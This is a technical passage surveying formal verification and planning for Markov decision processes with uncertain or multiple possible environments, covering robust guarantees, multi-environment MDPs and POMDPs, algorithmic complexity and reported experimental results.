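- Each parameter gets its own range, from which the program computes a range for each formula. This needs fewer linear programs but ignores links between parameters. If the data show that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, for example, the average of the two must be 1/2, but separate ranges of 0 to 1 allow it to be anything from 0 to 1.

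All three give valid guarantees. The researchers tested them on larger versions of the aircraft model, in which the probabilities also depend on the position along the grid. The table shows the bounds on the success probability of the truly best policy for the largest version, with 294,458 states, after 100,000 recorded runs:

| Method | Worst case | Best case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data only | 0.628 | 0.920 | 11 min |
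| One range per parameter | 0.550 | 0.928 | 15 min |
| One range per formula | 0.754 | 0.850 | 15 min |
| Parameters chosen for each state and action | 0.769 | 0.838 | 74 min |

Using one range per formula made the gap between the bounds three times narrower than pooling alone and took 28% longer. The most precise method narrowed the gap by a further 28%, but took five times as long again. On a rover model with 191,868 states, pooling gave a range of 0 to 0.797, and using one range per formula gave 0.488 to 0.515 in under two minutes. The most precise method did not finish within two hours.

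Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the ranges. For instance, the region is empty if the ranges for θ and 1 − θ are both 0.6 to 0.7. When the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most 0.1%, so an empty region is strong evidence that a formula is wrong. The paper recommends going back to the original ranges. But if those ranges come from pooled data, they also depend on the formulas, so recomputing them separately for each transition would be safer.

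A non-empty region doesn't prove that the formulas are right. Suppose the collision risks in the two encounters are really 0.45 and 0.65, perhaps because the pilot behaves differently the second time. Both lie between 0.4 and 0.7, so the data don't reveal the error, and the engineer still computes a guarantee of 0.24. The true chance of surviving both encounters is 0.55 × 0.35, or about 0.19, which is below that guarantee. Using separate ranges gives a much weaker but still correct guarantee of 0.09.

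### Treating the two aircraft as separate factors

Probabilities can also be linked because a single step combines several independent events. If the agent's aircraft climbs with probability p and the other with probability q, both climb with probability pq. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) describes each aircraft as a separate factor with its own uncertainty set. Nature chooses a distribution from each set, and the model multiplies these distributions.

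Suppose p lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and q between 0.1 and 0.3. PRISM's modelling language multiplies the bounds, which gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both climb | pq | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Only the agent climbs | p(1 − q) | 0.14 to 0.54 |
| Only the other aircraft climbs | (1 − p)q | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Neither climbs | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.28 to 0.72 |

If the aircraft are safe only when exactly one of them climbs, these ranges guarantee a probability of safety of at least 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. But the first lower bound requires p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, and the second requires p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. The true worst case is p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, where that probability is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

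Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case always combines a corner of one factor's uncertainty set with a corner of the other's. A program can find it by trying all the combinations, but their number can grow exponentially. The researchers therefore also use McCormick envelopes, which replace each product with four linear inequalities. For example, p − 0.2 and q − 0.1 are never negative, so their product isn't either, and multiplying it out gives

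pq ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02.

The inner minimum then becomes a linear program. In the example, this program also returns 0.26 if each aircraft's own probabilities are constrained to add up to one.

On a 20-by-24 version of the aircraft model, with 11,153 states and an uncertainty of 0.025 around each probability, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Guaranteed success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of corners | 0.73 | 2,536 s |
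| McCormick envelopes | 0.73 | 44 s |
| Multiplied ranges | 0.65 | 6 s |

The envelopes matched the exact value on all seven test problems, to the precision reported. They saved little time on some problems, such as a stock-trading model where both methods took about 67 seconds.

Factors also reduce the amount of data needed, because every recorded step provides information about both aircraft, wherever they are. Without factors, the engineer has to learn separately, for each position of the other aircraft, how the agent's aircraft responds. On a 15-by-15 grid, ordinary interval learning needed a million runs to reach a guarantee that learning with factors reached after about 60,000 with McCormick envelopes and about 100,000 with multiplied ranges.

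This saving depends on the aircraft moving independently at each step. If the same gust hits both, they may climb together more often than pq allows. Factors also allow p to change during the flight, so they solve a different problem from the parameter region.

### Most environments or all of them

A guarantee for every possible environment would be useless for the small aircraft model, because p can be arbitrarily close to 0, and an agent whose manoeuvres almost always fail can do little to avoid a collision. Such environments are rare under the distribution used in the experiments, with p below 0.5 in only 0.6% of all environments. A risk bound keeps these few cases from determining the guarantee.

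The guarantee does not limit how badly the policy does in the environments it leaves out. If the guaranteed success probability is 0.59 and the risk that an environment falls short of it is 2.7%, a flight in a randomly drawn environment succeeds with probability at least 0.973 × 0.59, or about 0.57. If the parameters describe the weather over a region, all flights on the same day share them, so every flight could fall short of the guarantee on about ten days a year. Reducing the risk bound to 0.1% would take at least 4,600 verification environments, even if the engineer knew each of them exactly. Like the drone's wind samples, these environments must also come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

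The parameter region avoids these problems when the environment is fixed, because its guarantee doesn't leave out any share of environments. But if the parameters change from day to day, pooling the data causes the same problem as it does with any other drift.

For changing parameters, an engineer could also choose a set of acceptable values, such as p ≥ 0.6, and compute the worst case over that set. In the experiments, p falls below 0.6 in about 3% of environments, which is close to the 2.7% risk bound. This guarantee might be lower than one from sampled environments, but she would know which conditions it excludes. If the crew can measure how well the aircraft is responding, they can avoid flying in those conditions.

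## One policy for several possible environments: when success can be made certain

Someone has removed one card from a standard deck of 52. A player may draw a card, look at it and shuffle it back in as often as she likes, and she wins if she names the missing card. She can win with probability 1 by drawing until she has seen 51 different cards and then naming the one she hasn't seen. This takes about 230 draws on average. She could go on drawing forever without seeing all 51, but the probability of that is zero.

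The code-breaking game Mastermind is similar. One player hides a code of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player says how close it was, which rules out some of the remaining codes. The missing card and the hidden code each come from a finite set and stay the same throughout the game, so the player can find out what they are by playing.

### A finite list of environments

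A multi-environment MDP has one set of states, one set of actions and a finite list of transition functions, one for each possible environment. One of these environments is the true one and stays fixed for the whole run. The agent observes the state but not which environment is true. The engineer looks for a single policy that meets the requirement in every environment, so she can't leave out a small share of bad environments, as she could with sampled aircraft parameters.

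*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model, motivated by the example of a treatment for two groups of patients that doctors cannot tell apart by diagnosis. The treatment has to work for both groups, but the doctor can adjust it to the patient's response. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) gives further uses, such as a robot in a maze with one of several known layouts. The model also covers an opponent who follows one of several known strategies, because fixing the strategy leaves an ordinary MDP.

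A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only an observation of each state, such as a fuel gauge that gives the same reading for several fuel levels. Making the environment part of the state turns a multi-environment MDP into a POMDP. Its states are pairs (s, i), where i is the number of the environment, and the agent observes only s. In most POMDPs the hidden part of the state can change, so information goes out of date. A robot that has located a person in the next room knows less about that person's position a minute later. The environment of a multi-environment MDP never changes, so the agent never loses knowledge about it (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024).

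The POMDP also needs a starting probability for each environment, which the engineer may not have. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves that these probabilities make no difference when the policy must succeed with probability 1. Suppose every environment has a probability of at least 0.1, and a policy succeeds with probability 0.999 on average. Its probability of failing in any one environment is then at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If the average is exactly 1, the policy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment.

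### Randomness, memory and limit-sure success

Raskin uses three small examples to show how these models differ from ordinary MDPs. In the simplest, a robot must choose between doors a and b. Door a leads to the goal in environment 1 and to a dead end in environment 2, and the reverse is true of door b. As with the pilot who either always climbs or always descends, the best the robot can do is toss a coin. In an ordinary MDP, reaching a goal never requires randomness.

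Now suppose the robot has a test action that it can try before choosing a door. The action leaves it where it is (a loop) with probability 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2. Otherwise, the robot moves one square aside and comes straight back. After each try, there is a 10% chance that it has to pick a door immediately. If it remembers only the latest result, it picks the right door with probability 2/3. If it counts all the results and follows the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie, that probability rises to 0.81, which is the best possible.

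No policy with finite memory reaches this optimum, because the lead of one result over the other can become arbitrarily large. If the robot's counter stops at 100, it records a lead of 150 as 100. After 120 results in the other direction, the counter favours the wrong side. Such runs are extremely rare, so the loss in success probability is tiny. Raskin and Sankur proved that finite-memory policies can always get as close as desired to any achievable success probability.

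In the remaining example, the robot decides when to pick a door. By repeating the test, it can bring its chance of error below any positive limit the engineer sets. That chance never reaches zero, because even in environment 2 every try so far may have been a loop. The goal is therefore reachable limit-surely but not almost surely. One policy succeeds with probability at least 0.99 in both environments and another with probability at least 0.999999, but no policy succeeds with probability 1 in both.

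Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate the same difference with cards. A player whose deck is missing a card can win almost surely. If the deck instead has 53 cards, one of them a duplicate, she can only name the card that has come up most often. A standard statistical bound shows that 2,640 draws are enough for her to be right at least 99% of the time, but after any number of draws, another card may have come up more often than the duplicated one by chance.

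Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that a policy doesn't need randomness to succeed almost surely or limit-surely. The coin toss between the doors helps only because the robot cannot get its probability of success close to 1.

### Ruling out environments with certainty

A transition is revealing if it is possible in some environments and impossible in others. Drawing the queen of hearts is revealing because it can't happen if the queen of hearts is the missing card. The agent's knowledge K is the set of environments that are consistent with everything it has observed. If action a takes it from state s to state s′, its new knowledge is

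K′ = { i in K : Pᵢ(s, a, s′) > 0 },

where Pᵢ is the transition function of environment i. K can shrink but never grow.

The knowledge construction pairs each state with each set of environments that might still be possible. With |S| states and |I| environments, there are at most |S| · 2^|I| pairs. In the missing-card example, K is the set of cards the player has not yet seen, so there are already about 4.5 quadrillion possible sets.

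A model checker must require success in each environment separately, so it can't treat the pairs of state and knowledge as the states of one ordinary MDP, although Raskin's survey describes the method in this way. Suppose a robot is in a room with a door. In environment 1 the door is unlocked but sticks on half of all attempts. In environment 2 the door is locked and there is no way out. A push can fail in both environments, so a failed push doesn't rule out either one. If the model checker combined the two environments into one MDP, each push would have some chance of opening the door, and pushing for ever would appear to succeed with probability 1. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) keeps the environments separate by adding the true environment as a hidden third component beside the state and the knowledge.

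The method of Chatterjee and colleagues avoids building all the pairs at once:

1. For each revealing transition, solve the smaller problem that starts from its next state with only the remaining environments. Replace the transition with a move to "won" or "lost", depending on the answer.
2. For each environment, find the states from which an agent that knew the environment could succeed with probability 1. Keep only the states that pass this test in every environment.
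3. Delete every state from which the agent can't be sure of staying among the states that are left. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From the remaining states, the agent can succeed without knowing the environment. It follows a policy designed for environment 1 for a fixed number of steps, then one designed for environment 2, and so on, repeating the cycle. These policies never leave the remaining states, so following a wrong one never rules out later success, and the right one has a chance of success in every round. For example, if exactly one of three doors is unlocked but sticks half the time, the robot can keep pushing the doors in turn until one opens. Each round succeeds with probability 1/2, so the robot eventually gets out with probability 1.

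Step 1 always leads to a smaller set of environments, so the nested problems are at most |I| levels deep. The program can solve them one at a time, keeping only each yes-or-no answer and reusing the memory. Its memory use therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the model. However, it may have to solve the same problem many times, so its running time can still be exponential.

The policy itself may also need a lot of memory. Suppose a machine has ten pairs of parts, and exactly one of the 20 parts is faulty. The robot can test each pair once. The test clears one of the two parts, never the faulty one, and if both are sound it clears one at random. The robot must then start one part from each pair, and starting the faulty part destroys the machine. To be certain of success, the robot has to remember which part each test cleared, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 20 pairs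 there would be over a million, although the model would have only twice as many environments and about twice as many states.

The almost-sure question depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Chatterjee and colleagues use this fact to discard environments that have the same possible transitions as another on the list. If an engineer listed a thousand combinations of the aircraft parameters p and q, all strictly between 0 and 1, the program would need to keep only one, leaving an ordinary MDP. The engineer needs to know which transitions each environment allows, but doesn't need data on their probabilities.

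### Identifying the environment by statistics

When no transition reveals the environment, the agent may still be able to identify it from frequencies. With the test action described above, the robot can make an odd number of tries and choose door a if most of them were loops. After one try it is right with probability 2/3, or 0.67. After three tries, it is right if at least two results point the right way, which happens with probability

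(2/3)³ + 3 · (2/3)² · (1/3) = 20/27, or about 0.74.

After five tries the probability is 0.79. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong after n tries with probability at most exp(−n/18). So 83 tries are enough for an error of at most 1%, and 249 are enough for one in a million.

The number of tries depends mainly on how different the environments are. If the loop had probability 0.51 in one environment and 0.49 in the other, the same bound would require about 23,000 tries for an error of 1%. In Raskin and Sankur's general rule for two environments, the memory that the policy needs grows with 1/η² but only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where η is the smallest difference between two unequal probabilities and ε is the permitted error.

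The robot can collect this much data only if it can keep testing safely. The algorithm therefore looks for groups of states in which the agent can stay indefinitely in every environment that is still possible. Such a group is useful if some transition inside it has different probabilities in two of the environments. The agent stays there until the observed frequencies favour some environments over others strongly enough, then drops the unlikely ones and continues with the rest.

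Chatterjee and colleagues describe another way to learn which environment a system is in, using an exit that exists in only one of them. Suppose a robot drives round a circuit. In environment 1, an exit to the goal opens on each lap with probability 0.1. Environment 2 has no such exit, so the robot must take a side road, which leads to the goal in environment 2 but to a hazard in environment 1. The robot can drive 44 laps and take the side road if no exit has opened by then. This policy always succeeds in environment 2. In environment 1 it fails only if the exit stays closed for all 44 laps, which has a probability of 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. More laps reduce the risk but never to zero, so success is again limit-sure but not almost sure.

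The robot can wait in the circuit because it is safe to use in both environments. With more environments, the order in which the agent rules them out can matter. For example, if a second circuit helps distinguish environments 2 and 3 but contains a hazard in environment 1, the robot has to rule out environment 1 before entering that circuit. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the main difficulty in the general case is finding a suitable order. Their algorithm solves this by recursion on the set of remaining environments, as in the almost-sure case.

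### How hard the questions are

Deciding whether a multi-environment MDP has an almost-sure or a limit-sure policy is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems. If the number of environments is fixed, both questions take only polynomial time. The table compares the models. An "ongoing" requirement is one such as visiting a charging station again and again:

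| Question | Ordinary MDP | Multi-environment MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal almost surely | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a goal limit-surely | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Meet an ongoing requirement almost surely | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Meet an ongoing requirement limit-surely | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

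"EXPTIME-complete" means that every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and "undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question for all models. Suilen and colleagues consider multi-environment MDPs worth studying because these models can describe an agent with incomplete information, yet algorithms exist for questions about them that are undecidable for POMDPs in general.

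Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the almost-sure question is PSPACE-hard by turning a logical puzzle into a multi-environment MDP. The puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "x is true or y is false". The variables are set one at a time, alternately by the agent and at random, and each condition becomes one environment. A run succeeds as soon as the condition for the actual environment is met. Since the agent doesn't know which condition that is, it has to meet all of them to be certain of success. It must be able to do this for every combination of random values, because each has a positive probability. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

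In this construction, no state can recur before the run ends, so the policy cannot collect statistics. Almost-sure and limit-sure success therefore coincide, and the same proof covers both. The difficulty comes from the number of environments, since each extra one can double the number of knowledge sets, while the number of states contributes only polynomially to it.

### Testing the method

Van der Vegt and colleagues wrote a program, PaGE, that decides whether a policy can reach a target almost surely. The user describes the model in PRISM's language and leaves some constants undefined. Each assignment of values to those constants gives one environment.

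PaGE first builds only part of the knowledge construction and solves that part twice, once counting all unexplored pairs as lost and once counting them as won. A winning policy exists if the agent wins even when unexplored pairs count as lost, and none exists if the agent can't win even when they count as won. Otherwise, PaGE explores further. It can therefore often find the answer without building all the pairs.

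The researchers compared PaGE with two existing methods for POMDPs. One builds a model of what the agent can believe about the hidden state. The other uses a SAT solver, a program that solves logical formulas, to search for larger and larger policies, so it can find a winning policy but can't show that none exists. Each program had 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. The table shows some of the running times in seconds. PaGE uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose what to explore next, and "reversed" marks runs that used the opposite order.

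| Model | Environments | States | PaGE | PaGE, reversed | Belief method | SAT method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 39 | 152 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 121.3 |
| Grid | 199 | 474 | Out of memory | 6.4 | Out of memory | Out of time |
| Catch | 256 | 14,641 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 16.2 | Out of time |
| Frogger | 99 | 4,000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | Out of time | Out of time |
| Exp | 20 | 43 | 197.6 | 131.4 | 217.6 | Out of time |
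| Exp | 24 | 51 | Out of memory | Out of time | Out of memory | Out of time |
| Mastermind, no winning policy | 81 | 21 | 38.6 | 41.1 | Out of memory | Not applicable |
| Exp, no winning policy | 24 | 50 | Out of memory | 8.3 | Out of memory | Not applicable |

PaGE was faster than the belief method on most models. The researchers attribute the few exceptions, such as Catch, to the belief method exploring states faster. The number of states in the original model did not predict the running time well. Frogger, with 4,000 states and 99 environments, took six seconds, while PaGE could no longer solve Exp after the model grew by four environments and eight states. The running time depends instead on how many different sets of environments the agent can encounter. For Frogger with 99 environments, PaGE built only 8,001 states, about two for each original state. For Exp with 20 environments, it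 built 448,443, more than 10,000 for each original state.

The order of exploration sometimes determined whether PaGE finished at all, and neither order was always better, so it is worth running both on a difficult model. In the Mastermind models, no policy wins with certainty. These versions presumably limit the number of guesses, since a player with unlimited guesses could try every code.

These experiments cover only almost-sure success. The limit-sure algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues is a theoretical result, and their paper reports no running times for it.

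### Why ranges give a different answer

An engineer could also model the robot with the test action and the two doors as an interval MDP. The loop's probability would range from 1/3 to 2/3, and each door would lead to the goal with a probability between 0 and 1. The worst-case value of this model is 0. Because the ranges don't link the two doors, door a can behave as in environment 2 and door b as in environment 1, so that both lead to a dead end. This can happen even if the probabilities stay fixed during the run.

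Adding the link improves the guarantee, but only part of the way:

| What nature may choose | Success the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The outcome of each door separately | 0 |
| One of the two environments, again at every step, before seeing the robot's action | 1/2 |
| One fixed environment, which may be a weighted average of the two | 1/2 |
| One of the two environments, fixed for the whole run | As close to 1 as required |

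If nature can switch environments at every step, the test results don't help the robot choose, because they only describe the past. A robot that follows the results of 249 tries will almost certainly pick the wrong door if the environment switches just before it chooses, so it can do no better than toss a coin. According to Raskin, the main difference between the two kinds of model is that robust MDPs usually let nature choose again at every step, so the agent gains nothing by learning. Raskin and Sankur therefore call guarantees from such models overly pessimistic when the real environment is fixed.

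The third row shows that a fixed environment isn't enough either. In an even mixture of the two environments, each door leads to the goal half the time, so no amount of testing can raise the robot's chances above 1/2. The robot can succeed with the list of two environments only because the list excludes this mixture. In the terms used earlier for robust MDPs, the uncertainty set is not convex.

The distinction between almost-sure and limit-sure success also depends on the list of possible environments. The two coincide in the robust MDPs of Asadi and colleagues, where an agent can't reduce its risk by observing for longer because its observations don't restrict what nature may do next.

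If wear or weather can change the probabilities during a run, the engineer needs ranges, because a guarantee based on a fixed list of environments wouldn't be valid. If the unknown part stays the same, such as the layout of a building, a list lets the agent use what it learns. But the list must contain the true environment. For example, if two cards are missing from the deck, a player who follows the policy for one missing card will never make a guess, because she will keep waiting for a fifty-first card.

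## One policy for several possible environments: how high a success probability can be guaranteed

When no policy can make success certain, the engineer wants to know the highest success probability a single policy can achieve. The answer depends on how she combines the results for the different environments. A shop that recommends products to thousands of customers may care about the average result, while a doctor who treats one patient of unknown type may want a treatment that works reasonably well for every type.

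### Worst case and average

Let Vᵢ(π) be the probability that policy π succeeds in environment i. The worst-case value is the highest level that a policy can guarantee in every environment:

max over policies π of [ min over environments i of Vᵢ(π) ].

The prior value requires a probability b(i) for each environment, called the prior, and averages over the environments instead:

max over policies π of Σ b(i) · Vᵢ(π).

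For the robot with two doors, where door a is right in environment 1 and door b in environment 2, the worst-case value is 1/2, which the robot achieves by tossing a coin. If both environments are equally likely, the prior value is also 1/2, but the robot can achieve it by always choosing door a. This average doesn't show that the policy never succeeds in environment 2.

With a prior over the possible environments, the model is an ordinary POMDP, and the best policy never needs to randomise. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the worst-case version isn't a POMDP, because an adversary chooses the environment and the agent may need to randomise.

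### Updating a belief

With a prior, the agent can summarise everything it has learned about the environment in a belief, which gives the current probability of each environment. If action a takes it from state s to state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(i) = b(i) · Pᵢ(s, a, s′) / Σⱼ b(j) · Pⱼ(s, a, s′).

Suppose the robot can use the test action from the previous section, which either leaves it in place or moves it aside, before it chooses a door. The prior is (1/4, 3/4), so environment 2 is three times as likely as environment 1. If the first test moves the robot aside, the calculation is as follows:

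| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Probability of moving aside | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Product | 1/12 | 6/12 |
| New belief | 1/7 | 6/7 |

If the robot stays in place instead, the new belief is (2/5, 3/5). Each result either doubles or halves the odds, so the belief depends only on how often each result has occurred.

The update needs one multiplication per environment, while the number of operations in the general formula for POMDPs grows with the square of the number of states. A model with 60 environments and 4,000 states becomes a POMDP with 240,000 states, so the general formula can have about 58 billion terms.

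### Customers and mazes

In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes: Efficient Analysis and Applications*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2020) used this saving to speed up two standard POMDP methods. Point-based value iteration computes a policy in advance from a sample of beliefs, while POMCP plans during the run by simulating possible futures from the current belief. Standard POMCP approximates the belief with a collection of guesses about the hidden state, called particles, and can lose track of the true state if no correct guess is left. The researchers replaced the particles with the exact belief.

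In their recommender system, the state is the customer's last few purchases, the action is a recommendation, and each group of similar customers is an environment. They tested it on artificial customers who each strongly prefer one item, and on records from the Foodmart retail data set, which they divided into five groups. For comparison, they also solved a single MDP that lumps all customers together. The table shows how often the customer chose the top recommendation, with later choices discounted:

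| Data | Items | Groups | States | Single MDP | POMCP, particles | POMCP, exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10 | 10 | About 100 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Artificial | 8 | 8 | About 38,000 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Artificial | 60 | 60 | About 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Foodmart | 22 | 5 | 507 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Foodmart | 3 | 5 | 9,841 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On the artificial data, the single MDP did no better than picking an item at random. With 60 items, computing the belief exactly was ten times as accurate as approximating it with particles, and took 7 minutes instead of 107. On the real data, the groups had similar tastes, so telling them apart hardly affected the top recommendation, but it improved the ranking of the other items when there were 22 of them.

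The researchers also placed a robot in one of several mazes. It knew all the layouts but not which one it was in:

| Grid | Possible mazes | States | Average probability given to the true maze | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25, many walls | 60 | About 2,500 | 0.97 | 67% |
| 50 × 50, no walls | 30 | About 10,000 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 5 × 5, no walls | 60 | About 100 | 0.50 | 92% |

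Walls help the robot recognise which maze it is in. Without them, it learns more about this only when it enters a square that is a goal in one of the mazes. On the smallest grid, the paper's version of point-based value iteration finished in about 75 minutes, while the general version had not finished after 11 hours. Neither could solve the two larger grids in the time allowed.

In a third test, the maze was known, but the rate at which the robot's moves went astray could be any of eight values from 0 to 0.45. A general POMDP solver always took a short path beside a trap and often crashed when the error rate was high. The specialised solver crashed much less often at high error rates, but reached the goal less often at low ones because it allowed for a high rate. It took 30 seconds per run, compared with 1,479 for the general solver.

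These recommenders can learn from a customer's refusals, but a refusal sometimes ends the session. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) studies this case, again using a belief over user types. It proves that the best policy stops experimenting after finitely many steps, and its specialised algorithm outperformed the POMDP solver SARSOP, particularly when there were many user types.

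All these results are averages over test runs under an assumed prior. They don't bound the success probability, either on average or in the worst environment.

### Dropping unlikely environments

Bordais and Raskin give an algorithm that approximates the prior value to any chosen precision, even for requirements without a deadline. No algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general. The problem is difficult because the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, but three facts reduce them to a finite number.

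Similar beliefs have similar values. Moving 0.02 of probability from one environment to another changes any policy's average success probability by at most 0.02, because the policy's success probability in each environment lies between 0 and 1.

The agent can therefore drop an unlikely environment with little effect on the value. If it moves all the probability from an environment with belief 0.01 to another environment, the value changes by at most 0.01.

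Finally, the belief in at least one environment almost certainly becomes very small at some point if the agent makes enough distinguishing observations. An action is distinguishing if its outcome probabilities differ between environments. For the robot in environment 2, each test doubles the odds in favour of the truth with probability 2/3 and halves them with probability 1/3. On average, this gives a net doubling every three tests, so after 30 tests the odds have typically grown about a thousandfold. The observations aren't independent, because the agent's policy can choose each test based on earlier results, so Bordais and Raskin had to extend Hoeffding's inequality to prove the general result.

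The algorithm works as follows:

1. If only one environment is left, solve it as an ordinary MDP.
2. If some environment has become unlikely enough, or the agent has made a preset number of distinguishing observations, drop the least likely environment and start again with the rest.
3. Otherwise, update the belief for every possible result of every distinguishing action, and call the algorithm again to find the value v after that result.
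4. Replace each of these results with a move to "won" with probability v and to "lost" with probability 1 − v, then solve the resulting ordinary MDP.

Step 4 works because the belief doesn't change between distinguishing observations. Step 2 may drop an environment when the preset number is reached and none has become unlikely, but the number is so large that this is very improbable and hardly affects the average.

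Suppose the robot starts with equal odds, drops an environment when its belief in that environment falls to 1% or less, and after each test has a 10% chance of having to pick a door immediately. It drops an environment when one result has occurred seven more times than the other, because the odds are then 128 to 1. That leaves 13 beliefs in which both environments are still possible, one for each difference from −6 to 6. Dropping the less likely environment changes the computed value by at most 1/129, or about 0.008.

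### The worst prior gives the worst-case value

Bordais and Raskin also prove that the worst-case value equals the lowest prior value over all possible priors. In the two-door example, if environment 1 has probability p, the best policy chooses the likelier door and succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p). That probability is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals the 1/2 that the coin toss guarantees.

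The first half of the proof shows that the worst-case value can't exceed any prior value, because a policy that succeeds with probability at least v in every environment also averages at least v under any prior. The other half applies von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which the agent picks a policy at random and nature picks an environment at random. By the theorem, the game has the same value whichever player announces their probabilities first. That value is the lowest prior value if nature goes first and the best guarantee over all environments if the agent does, so the two are equal. A single policy that randomises at each step can achieve the same results as picking a whole policy at random at the start.

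The worst prior need not be uniform. Suppose door b is defective, so that in environment 2 it leads to the goal only half the time and otherwise jams for good. Door a then succeeds with average probability p and door b with (1 − p)/2:

| Probability of environment 1 | Better door | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | b | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | Either | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | a | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | a | 0.80 |

The worst prior is 1/3, so the worst-case value is 1/3. To guarantee this value, the robot must choose door a with probability 1/3 and door b with probability 2/3. At the worst prior, always choosing door a gives the same average success probability, but it never succeeds in environment 2. Finding the worst prior therefore gives the worst-case value but not necessarily a policy that guarantees it.

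### How hard approximation is

A program can approximate the worst-case value by computing the prior value for a grid of priors. With two environments, 101 evenly spaced priors give a result within 0.005 of the true value, apart from any error in the prior values themselves. A search that narrows in on the lowest prior value needs far fewer priors. With ten environments, a grid with the same spacing has about four trillion priors. Processing them one at a time takes little memory but a great deal of time.

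The formal bounds are for the gap problem, in which the program is given a threshold α and a margin ε and must answer "yes" if the value is at least α and "no" if it is at most α − ε. Either answer is acceptable in between. Bordais and Raskin solve this problem for both readings in exponential space, or in polynomial space if probabilities in the input are written in unary, so that a fraction such as 1/1,000 takes about a thousand symbols. The notation matters because a few extra digits can describe environments that are much harder to tell apart. The earlier algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues for the worst-case value needed doubly exponential space.

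The problem is NP-hard even for two environments with probabilities written in unary, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. These results are theoretical, and the paper reports no running times. As of Raskin's 2026 survey, deciding whether the value is at least α, with no margin, was still an open problem for both readings, even when the objective is only to reach a goal.

### When the state is hidden as well

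So far the agent has always observed its own state. Bordais and Raskin show that their method also works for some POMDPs in which it doesn't. In these POMDPs, once the agent knows the exact state, it always knows the state from then on. A program can check this condition quickly, but converting such a POMDP into a multi-environment MDP can make it exponentially larger.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, dropped this condition. Their model is a finite list of POMDPs that may differ in their transitions, observations and rewards. In one example, several experts disagree about how the population of an endangered bird species responds to conservation measures. Each expert's model is an environment, and the aim is to find a single policy with the highest worst-case reward. The experts must measure reward on the same scale, or the differences between their models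 will partly reflect their choice of units.

Bovy and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a single POMDP in which an adversary chooses the initial belief. Their algorithm uses the fact that a fixed plan's value under a belief is the average of its values from each possible starting state, weighted by the belief. In the example with the defective door, "choose a" has the values (1, 0) and "choose b" has the values (0, 1/2). A linear program finds the belief that minimizes the best plan's value, here (1/3, 2/3). A second linear program finds the mix of plans that guarantees that value.

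A full model has too many plans to list, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the worst initial belief for the plans it has, then searches for better plans from that belief. Like interval iteration, it stops when its lower and upper bounds on the value are close enough.

Running time rose sharply with the number of environments. In one test, a robot on a 3-by-3 grid must collect a valuable rock, but doesn't know which rock is valuable. Finding the robust policy took about twice as long as solving the environments separately when there were two rocks, and so two environments, and 65 times as long when there were four. For one version of the bird problem with five states and three experts, the policy found within an hour guaranteed a reward of 35.8, but the upper bound was still 6.8 higher. In the rock problem, the robust policy earned almost as much as policies designed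 for the individual environments, and far more than the worst result from a policy designed for the wrong environment.

In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that computing the worst-case value is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as for a single POMDP. A mix of at most n deterministic policies is enough for n environments. Their practical algorithm records each plan's reward in every environment and discards a plan if another does at least as well in all of them.

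They compared this algorithm with that of Bovy and colleagues, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Problem | States | Environments | Steps | Bovy and colleagues | Brice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 48 | 2 | 2 | 304 s | 0.02 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 grid | 35 | 2 | 6 | 43 s | 19 s |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 grid | 32 | 2 | 7 | Out of time | 154 s |
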